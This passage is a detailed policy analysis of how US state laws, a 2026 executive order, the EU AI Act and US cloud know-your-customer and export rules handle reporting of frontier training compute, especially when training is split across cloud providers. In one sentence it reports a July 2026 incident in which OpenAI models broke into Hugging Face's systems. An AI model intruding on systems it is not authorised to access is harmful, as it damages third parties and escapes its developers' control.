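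New York could ask for more without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which might let the office add questions about planned training runs or suppliers. A developer would probably object that a form about ownership and contact details can't be used to ask about those subjects. The law isn't in force, so there is no sign yet of how the office will use this power.

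The May 2026 text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a similar statement. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and a company that should have filed but hasn't can be fined $1,000 a day. A public list would at least let cloud providers, journalists and rival developers notice who is missing.

New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state, so using one cloud provider's data centre there could bring a model under the law even if it was trained mostly elsewhere. But the location of the machines will rarely matter, because a developer that offers its model to people in these states is covered anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover effectively every major frontier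 developer in the world.

### What the Illinois audits could find

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The May text gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

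An auditor with that access could add up a model's operations across cloud providers, because the developer has the invoices and training records from all of them. It is less clear whether an auditor would do so, because the audit tests compliance with the rules on frameworks and model reports, and the bill doesn't mention checking training compute. If a developer had registered one model and estimated a second at 9 × 10^25 operations, an auditor might reasonably ask why the framework leaves out the second model, and ask to see the calculation. But if the second model were the company's only one, the company would not consider itself a frontier developer and would not hire an auditor. Audits are therefore better suited to catching mistakes by companies already in the system than to finding companies that should be in it.

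### Whom the revenue test leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic are far above $500 million in revenue. The revenue test mostly excludes companies that have raised a lot of money but sold very little, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. On the figures used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could pay that before it has any customers.

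The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the test by training its models in a small subsidiary. It doesn't cover a start-up that a cloud provider has invested in unless the provider controls it. The test also uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February doesn't become a large developer until the following January.

A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a framework, summarise internal risks, register or hire an auditor. So a start-up could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use and, if it had no critical safety incidents, send nothing to any of the three states.

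New York's penalty clause names only large developers, as does the main penalty clause in the Illinois bill. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also exempts colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

Spending on computing would be a better test than revenue for a rule meant to help the government identify who is training very large models. There is a reasonable case for the revenue test, since paperwork costs a small company proportionately more, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier, whatever its sales.

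### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government returned to the subject on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order contains no compute threshold and instead directs agencies to develop classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on these tests to become a "covered frontier model".

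Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Testing what a model can do avoids the problem of divided training, since the result is the same however many cloud providers the developer used. It also avoids the arguments about synthetic data and distillation, because a small distilled model that is good at hacking can qualify. But the government has to wait until there is a model to test, whereas under the September 2024 proposal it could ask about training six months ahead.

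The Congressional Research Service says the new arrangement may have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders will have trouble judging any of this while the tests are classified.

Developers may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The same analysis notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and raises the question of how such steps will affect companies' compliance. It also says that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. The order doesn't require them to report how many operations the training took or which cloud providers' machines they used.

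## What developers must report in the European Union

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and intends to offer it in the EU must notify the European Commission, usually before training starts, and include its estimate of the total number of operations. This duty under the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2, 2026. The duty falls only on the developer, regardless of how many cloud providers it uses.

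### The threshold and the two-week notice

Article 51 of the Act defines a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that has them. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps that figure.

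Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins, because they book their chips well in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to send the notice. If it is below, they have to keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it is going to cross the threshold.

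The notice must give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Adding up the suppliers' shares

For the three-provider model from earlier, the developer would report a total of 1.5 × 10^26 in the notice. It has to add up all three shares before pre-training starts at provider A, even though the reinforcement learning at provider B may be months away.

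The notice doesn't have to name A, B or C, or give their shares. The Commission may still learn about the split, depending partly on how the developer estimates its compute. If the developer counts chips and hours, it would naturally do so one site at a time, and its description would probably show this. If it multiplies parameters by tokens instead, it can explain the whole calculation without mentioning a cloud provider.

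Estimates based on chips can be less accurate when suppliers use different hardware. The European Commission suggests averaging the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. Suppose A supplies 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, which run at 40% of that, and B supplies 10,000 chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15, which run at 20%. Together they perform 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. Averaging the speeds and the percentages separately across all the chips gives 1.5 × 10^19, about 15% too high, because the faster chips ran at a lower percentage of their peak. That is within the 30% error the Commission tolerates, but calculating each supplier's share and adding them is more accurate.

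The developer can measure most of this itself, because its own software runs on the rented chips. The exception is the compute used to generate private synthetic text that it buys from another company. Suppose a developer plans to use 6 × 10^24 operations at provider A and 2 × 10^24 at provider B, and buys text that took the seller 3 × 10^24 operations to generate. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. A developer that never asks the seller for its figure could miss the two-week deadline, because the two weeks can run from when the model meets the threshold as well as from when the developer learns that it will.

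### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. The argument has to be about what the model can do. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, reasoning that the underlying risk remains and the developer still has to manage it.

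The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. It also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should have a much better chance than one at 1.5 × 10^26. On the figures used earlier, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about three days, so a model just above the threshold is unlikely to be among the most advanced of 2026.

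Developers that contest the presumption keep their duties until the Commission tells them it has accepted their arguments. The Commission can reverse that decision if it relied on substantially incomplete or misleading information. An estimate that left out one cloud provider's share of the compute might count as substantially incomplete, particularly if the developer had argued that its model was only slightly over the threshold.

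The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notice from the developer. If it discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the developer, whose duties date back to when the model met the condition. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the number of parameters and business users. In that case, the duties begin when the developer hears of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission could use this second power to designate a capable distilled model that took very little computation to train.

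### What the documentation must contain

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, or to national authorities. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that rents its machines may not know how much electricity they used, and the annex allows it to estimate energy consumption from the computing resources. The annex does not ask for the names of cloud providers or for each provider's share.

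The duty to record training compute starts far below 10^25 operations. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A developer that calculates 9 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to send a notice, but it should have the figure on file. The American state laws don't require a developer to record its total if it calculates that the total is below the threshold.

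However, the figure on file may leave out some of the computation. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data. The broader count, which includes generating private synthetic data, applies when a developer checks whether its model crosses 10^25 operations. If the documentation follows the narrower definition, a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another 2 × 10^24 for private synthetic data could be listed at 9 × 10^24, although its total for the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25. An official checking the model against the threshold would have to ask for that total.

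Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence with its parameters public don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. So a developer that underestimates the total training compute for an open model can wrongly conclude that it needs neither a notice nor the records that would show the mistake.

The Act lets the Commission set detailed methods for measuring computing resources and energy, so that developers' figures are comparable and verifiable. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 put energy reporting among the items to set aside for now.

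### Do the rules reach cloud providers?

Supplying computing power for someone else's training run does not create a reporting duty under the Act. The closest rule requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have written agreements with their suppliers of tools and services. It does not cover reporting the training of general-purpose models.

Hosting a model doesn't make a cloud company its legal "provider". In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, and the developer still has the duties. The same reasoning should apply to a company that hosts the training. If several organisations have a model developed together, the legal provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the group as a whole. A cloud company that helped design a model and sold it under its own name would be in a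 different position from one that only rented out chips.

Article 91 likewise lets the Commission ask "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" for its documentation and any other information needed to assess that provider's compliance (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it wants and the deadline (the European Commission's *Article 91*). It can't use this article to request information from Amazon about a model that Anthropic trained on Amazon's machines. It can ask Amazon about the models Amazon itself develops, to assess Amazon's own compliance.

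The Commission can still get much of the same evidence from the developer. "Any additional information" is broad enough to cover contracts, invoices and logs from every cloud provider, as long as the Commission needs them to check the estimate. But it has to suspect that a supplier exists before it can ask for that supplier's invoices, and it can't compare the developer's copies with the supplier's records unless the supplier volunteers them. The Commission's other main investigative power, testing the model itself, is little help because a finished model contains no reliable record of where it was trained.

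The security rules affect cloud providers indirectly. The developer of a model classed as posing systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The AI Office treats a serious security breach at that infrastructure, including the theft of parameters, as a reportable incident. If hackers copied a model's parameters from provider B, the developer would have to report the theft, but could do so only if it or B noticed. A developer that uses several cloud providers therefore needs a contract with each that requires the provider to warn it promptly of a breach.

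Staff at a cloud provider may be able to report voluntarily. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool through which people "working with" model developers can report possible violations. That phrase might well include a cloud company engineer who supports a developer's training run, though the Commission probably had the developer's own staff in mind.

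### Models kept off the EU market

The duties depend on where the developer offers the model, not where it trains it. They cover an American developer that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in France, but not a developer that trains entirely in Finland and offers the model only outside the EU.

The notice may be due before training starts, when the developer may not yet have decided where to offer the model. The European Commission refers to developers that are training or planning a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A developer that hasn't decided can probably wait to give notice, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it had decided earlier than it claimed.

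The Commission also considers a model to be on the market when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house. She starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

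The Commission's examples don't settle whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses to build other models. Suppose a developer trains a very large model across three cloud providers, never releases it, and uses it to generate the training data for a small model that it sells in Europe. The large model looks essential to the product in that the small one wouldn't exist without it. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the developer would say it used the large model that way.

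Developers can keep a model out of the EU by clearly excluding its distribution and use there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to notify the Commission of a training compute total it had no part in calculating, using figures from a developer with no duty under the Act to supply them.

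### When a second company trains the model further

A company that trains someone else's model further takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models differently.

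The second company may not know the original total, because the first developer doesn't have to publish it. If the second company can't estimate the total either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training | Second company adds | Its limit | Result |
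|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26, known | 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | No new duties |
| 1.5 × 10^26, unknown | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Second company must notify |
| 9 × 10^24, known | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No new duties, though the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^24, known | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Second company must notify, at a combined 1.3 × 10^25 |

The first two cases differ only in what the second company knows, so a developer that keeps its total training compute secret can create duties for its customers. In the third case, the finished model is over the 10^25 threshold, but apparently nobody has to report it, because the first developer stopped below the threshold and the second company did too little training to become the provider. If the Commission found out, it could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative, or it could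 designate the model.

The test applies only to companies acting for themselves. If a developer hires a contractor to do its reinforcement learning, the contractor's operations count toward the developer's total. It is less clear whether a customer is acting for itself when it fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the parameters. The European Commission would decide such cases one by one, and it considers control over the parameters an important factor.

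### Enforcement in December 2026

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. It isn't clear whether any of the questions concerned training compute or cloud providers.

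The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and says it will use its formal powers where these are not sufficient (the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

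The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models in the EU by 2030. Checking one developer's estimate against invoices from five suppliers would take a noticeable part of the present team's time.

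The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but did not change the notice requirement or the August 2026 start of enforcement. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 still have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the extra time seems to also cover further training of those models.

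The Commission can amend the threshold under Article 51 without another law. LexisNexis reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but it appears not to have changed by early December. Raising it to 10^26 would make divided training matter more in Europe, because no provider's share of the three-provider model's training would then reach the threshold.

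Outsiders can't see which models developers have reported. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list, and no developer's notice seems to be public. The list would not have to include the number of operations or the companies whose machines performed them.

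## What cloud providers were asked to report

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposal never became a final rule, and it would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The government has since turned to export controls. A rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The 2024 proposal has no clause for adding up one customer's use of several providers, and it is unclear whether the 2026 rule counts use across unrelated providers together.

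### From tracing hackers to reporting AI training

The plan for know-your-customer rules in the American cloud industry began as a measure against hackers. *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, describes foreign attackers who rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can obtain any records. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, payments, contact details and the internet addresses they logged in from.

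The order does not mention AI. It sets no minimum size, since a hacker may need only one small server. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate dealings with foreigners when a threat comes from abroad. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 relied on the same law for its cloud provisions, which largely explains why they cover only foreign customers. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the developers' duty, has no such limit.

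Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules for reporting AI training. Cloud providers would have to report whenever a foreign person "transacts" with them to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have to give its American supplier the same information, and the supplier would have to cut off any reseller that didn't. The section only told the Department to propose these rules, so no cloud provider had to report anything until they were final.

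### Checking who the customer is

The Bureau of Industry and Security published one proposal for both orders on January 29, 2024. It would have required each cloud provider to write its own programme for identifying customers and certify it to the Bureau every year.

A provider would first have had to find out whether a customer or any of its "beneficial owners" was foreign. A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, so a company registered in Delaware but controlled by someone in Dubai would not have counted as purely American. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the provider would have had nothing more to do. Otherwise, it would have had to verify their identities before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

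The annual certificate also had to describe the tools the provider used to detect training runs that could produce a large model. So the Bureau expected providers to actively monitor for such runs by foreign customers.

An American reseller would have had the same duties as any other cloud provider, though it could have adopted its supplier's programme. The Bureau has no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal put duties on their American suppliers. A supplier would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller checked its own customers, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed a problem.

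Resellers could have made divided training slightly easier to notice. Suppose a foreign developer rents from two foreign resellers, and both buy their capacity from provider A. Each reseller that knew about the training would have had to report it to A. If both reported, A would have seen the developer's name twice and could have added the two figures together, though the proposal did not require it to.

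The Bureau said that the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies were not American providers. A subsidiary in Ireland that rents machines from its American parent and rents them on to a German developer seems to be a foreign reseller, but the proposal doesn't say so explicitly.

### When a provider would have had to report

Proposed section 7.308 required a report on any "covered transaction". This is a deal by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. As described earlier, the Bureau left the size of such a model to later technical conditions. It gave four examples:

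1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions.
2. An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model.
3. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The plans are below the technical conditions at first, but changes during training give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet them. The deal becomes a covered transaction at that point.
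4. An American company trains a large model for a foreign one on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report, and the example gives no duty to the owner of the building.

The second example matters because cloud companies often invest in their AI customers, and a customer that pays with credits may not be invoiced for chip-hours. Amazon has invested in OpenAI, but the rule would not have covered a deal of that kind because OpenAI is American.

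Providers had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, and the supplier had to file with the Bureau within 30 days of the transaction. If the Bureau asked for more information, the provider had another 15 days to supply it.

The report would have identified the customer and given its payment details and the internet addresses it used. For the training run, the provider had to state:

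- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the type of AI chip used
- how the model's parameters were protected, and any thefts or similar incidents in the previous four years.

Much of this information is easier for a developer to report than for a cloud provider. A provider knows which chips it rents out, but it would normally have to ask the customer about past thefts or the total number of operations. The Bureau nonetheless estimated that a report would take about 20 minutes on average. That seems plausible if the provider only writes down what it already knows, but much too low if it has to investigate.

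### What counts as knowledge

The duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Bureau took its definition from export control law, where people also count as knowing something if they are aware that it is highly probable, consciously disregard the facts, or deliberately avoid learning them. A provider therefore could not have protected itself by telling its sales staff not to ask what customers were training.

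The word "could" makes the duty potentially very broad. Suppose the Bureau had set the technical conditions at 10^26 operations. By the earlier figures, about 8,000 H100s can perform that many in a year. Any foreign customer with a one-year lease on 8,000 H100s could therefore train a covered model, even if it planned only to run existing models for its users. A provider that read the rule this way would have reported every large foreign lease.

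The narrower reading requires the customer to at least be planning to train something. All four examples support it, since they involve training that somebody has agreed to or intends to do. But providers would have had a strong reason to report doubtful cases. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a provider that failed to report a $100 million lease risked a $200 million fine. Wilful violations were crimes, and individuals faced up to 20 years in prison.

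### A foreign developer with three providers

Suppose the developer in the earlier three-provider example were French and the Bureau had set the technical conditions at 10^26 operations for the whole model. Neither A's share (8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training) nor B's (5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning) reaches 10^26, but the whole model does. B's deal therefore results in the training of a covered model, and whether B has to report depends on what B knows.

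If the developer's engineers tell B how much pre-training the model has already had, B can add the two figures and has 15 days to report. If B knows only that a customer has rented chips for reinforcement learning, it probably has no duty. B's duty is less clear if, for example, the developer has announced a very large pre-training run at A and B has decided not to ask whether this was the same model. A regulator could call that deliberate avoidance.

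No clause required a provider to ask its customers about their other suppliers, and none combined a customer's use across providers. Two careful, honest providers could therefore each conclude they had nothing to report. C, which only generates text, would have had reason to report only if it knew its output was going into a covered model, and even then the rule might not have applied.

If A and B had both reported, the Bureau would have received two forms about one model. Providers were asked for the operations "used in the training run", but were not told whether to give their own share or the total. The form also had no shared name or number for the model. The Bureau could request any information bearing on national security risks, so it could have asked follow-up questions about other providers, but only if it already suspected that the two reports were connected.

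The broad reading of "could", which covers the capacity a customer rents and not just what it uses, would have caught more cases of divided training. Developers often lease more capacity than one training stage needs, so a provider whose share is 5 × 10^25 operations may have rented out enough chips for 10^26. The broad reading would also have produced many reports about customers who weren't training anything large.

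These duties apply only to foreign developers. A, B and C would have had nothing to report about an American developer, even if A's share alone were ten times the threshold.

### "A single datacenter"

Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order had its own definition of a covered model, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The model had to require more than 10^26 operations. According to the Federal Register, it also had to be one that "is trained on a computing cluster" with machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

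On a strict reading, all the training must happen on one such cluster. A model trained at two sites falls outside the definition, however many operations the training takes and even if both sites belong to the same cloud provider. This is probably the more natural reading, since a model trained half in Ohio and half in Texas was not trained in a single data centre.

A looser reading treats the size of the model and the type of cluster as separate tests. The order says that the model must require more than 10^26 operations and that somebody must train it on a qualifying cluster, but not that all the operations must take place on that cluster. If A's cluster qualifies, a model pre-trained at A and finished at B passes both tests, because it requires 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the developer trained it, in part, on a qualifying cluster. This reading is harder to apply when two sites run the same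 stage at once than when each stage happens at one site, though one could argue that the developer is then training the model on two qualifying clusters.

The looser reading fits the order's purpose better, because training a model in two buildings doesn't make it less useful to hackers. A court might still have preferred the strict reading, since American courts tend to resolve real doubts about criminal rules in the defendant's favour. Nobody had to settle the question, because there was never a final rule for the definition to apply to.

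The size requirement left an even larger gap. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to perform 10^20 operations a second at their 16-bit speed. A developer with 50,000 H100s in one building could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days, but at 16-bit speed the cluster would be too small for the model to be covered. The definition didn't say which speed to use, and at the faster 8-bit speed, 50,000 H100s would be just about enough.

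This wording was understandable in 2023, when very large training runs generally took place on one big cluster. The drafters may have wanted a description that a cloud provider could check against its own equipment without knowing much about the model. But the wording tied a rule about models to the practice of training them on a single cluster.

### Reports about large clusters

The same order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. Unlike the duty proposed for cloud providers, this one covered clusters used by American developers as well as foreign ones.

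The interim test for a cluster used the same wording about a single data centre and the same 10^20 operations a second. In its September 2024 proposal, the Bureau dropped the single-data-centre wording and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It gave no reason for either change. It also specified that peak speed should be measured "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds advertised for chips when they skip zeros.

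Dropping the co-location words could have changed what a cloud provider with several sites had to report. Suppose a provider has 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings and joins them with very fast links. Each building has a peak of 6 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is below the limit, but together they exceed it at 1.2 × 10^20. The provider would have had nothing to report under the 2023 wording, but under the 2024 wording the two buildings might have counted as one cluster, depending on whether a link between buildings is "data center networking".

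It is much less clear what would have happened if the two buildings had belonged to different cloud providers, since neither provider would have possessed the whole cluster. The developer renting both might in some sense have "come into possession" of it, but that phrase is a strained way to describe renting.

Cluster reports would have described a provider's machines but not its customers. A report might have shown that provider A had 200,000 chips in Ohio, but not whether one developer was using all of them or a thousand companies were sharing them. The Bureau could have asked about customers in its follow-up questions, but the proposal didn't require it to.

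### California's vetoed customer checks

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because he disagreed with regulating models by their size and cost.

The bill would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. A covered model was roughly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would not have had to send any of this to the state routinely, but the attorney general could have asked for the records.

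| | January 2024 federal proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | All |
| What triggers the duty | Knowledge of a deal that could result in a large model | A customer using enough computing power for a covered model |
| Must the provider ask about the customer's plans? | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Does the government receive a report? | Yes, within 15 days | Only if the attorney general asks |
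| Does it add up several providers? | No | No |

SB 1047 would have been more useful for divided training in one respect, because an operator that had to ask whether OpenAI planned to train a covered model would have learned the answer even if it would do only part of the training. But an operator had to ask only if the computing power a customer got from it was enough to train a whole covered model. For the three-provider model, this would have depended on whether the bill counted the chips the developer had leased or the operations it performed on them.

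California's SB 53, which the state passed a year later, kept the duties on developers but dropped those on cloud providers, including customer checks.

### Objections from the public

The Bureau's published replies to public comments predate the AI proposal. They respond to 21 comments on a September 2021 notice that dealt only with the hacking order. Comments on the January 2024 proposal were due by April 29, 2024, but the Bureau never published a reply to them because no final rule followed.

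Several of the older objections still matter for AI. Some commenters argued that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to get around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded the objection but did not answer it directly. The objection is weaker for AI developers than for hackers. A hacker can rent one server with a stolen credit card, but a customer that wants 69 million chip-hours has to negotiate a contract and pay well over $100 million, which is hard to do under a false name.

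Others warned that the rules would cost too much. The Bureau replied that each provider could design a programme to suit its size and risks. It estimated the yearly cost at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million. The range was so wide because the Bureau did not know whether the rules would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It reached the upper figure by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, so the true cost would probably have been nearer the lower figure. Few providers could host an AI training run of 10^26 operations.

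A third group expected foreign customers to move to foreign cloud companies if the Bureau used its proposed power to restrict customers from particular countries. The Bureau replied that it would consider the effect on American companies' competitiveness before using that power. The same worry applies to reporting, because a French developer that doesn't want its training plans sent to the US government might choose a European provider, and the Bureau would then learn less than before.

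Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. The Bureau decided to let providers skip the identity checks if they had a good programme for preventing abuse, and said it would look favourably on those that joined a consortium for sharing data about cyberattacks. Exempt providers would still have to report on AI training. The consortium was the closest the proposal came to having providers share information with each other, but it was meant to catch hackers, and the Bureau did not suggest using it to add up training operations across providers.

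### After January 2025

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he also removed the instruction behind the AI reports. He did not revoke his own earlier Executive Order 13984, so the identity checks on foreign customers still had a basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the 2024 proposal as neither enacted nor finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has formally withdrawn the proposal since then, but providers have no duties under it either way.

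Policymakers in Washington shifted their attention to export controls, which already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. These controls leave a gap for cloud computing because the Bureau does not consider renting out computing power to be an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a licence might therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

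The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before it was due to take effect (Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025)). For the next year and a half, the government dealt with remote access in smaller steps.

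In January 2026 the Bureau (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters applying for these licences must list any intended cloud customers who are from, or have parent companies in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The government therefore learns the names of some remote users, but not what they train.

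In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters need licences to supply advanced chips to companies anywhere outside China that have Chinese parents. BIS also said that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop ongoing use.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A much stricter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

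The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than those the 2024 proposal was aimed at.

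The rule's limit also depends on the computing power that a data centre supplies, which the operator knows from its contracts. The operator doesn't have to work out whether the customer is training a model or how many operations have already been used to train it elsewhere. Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

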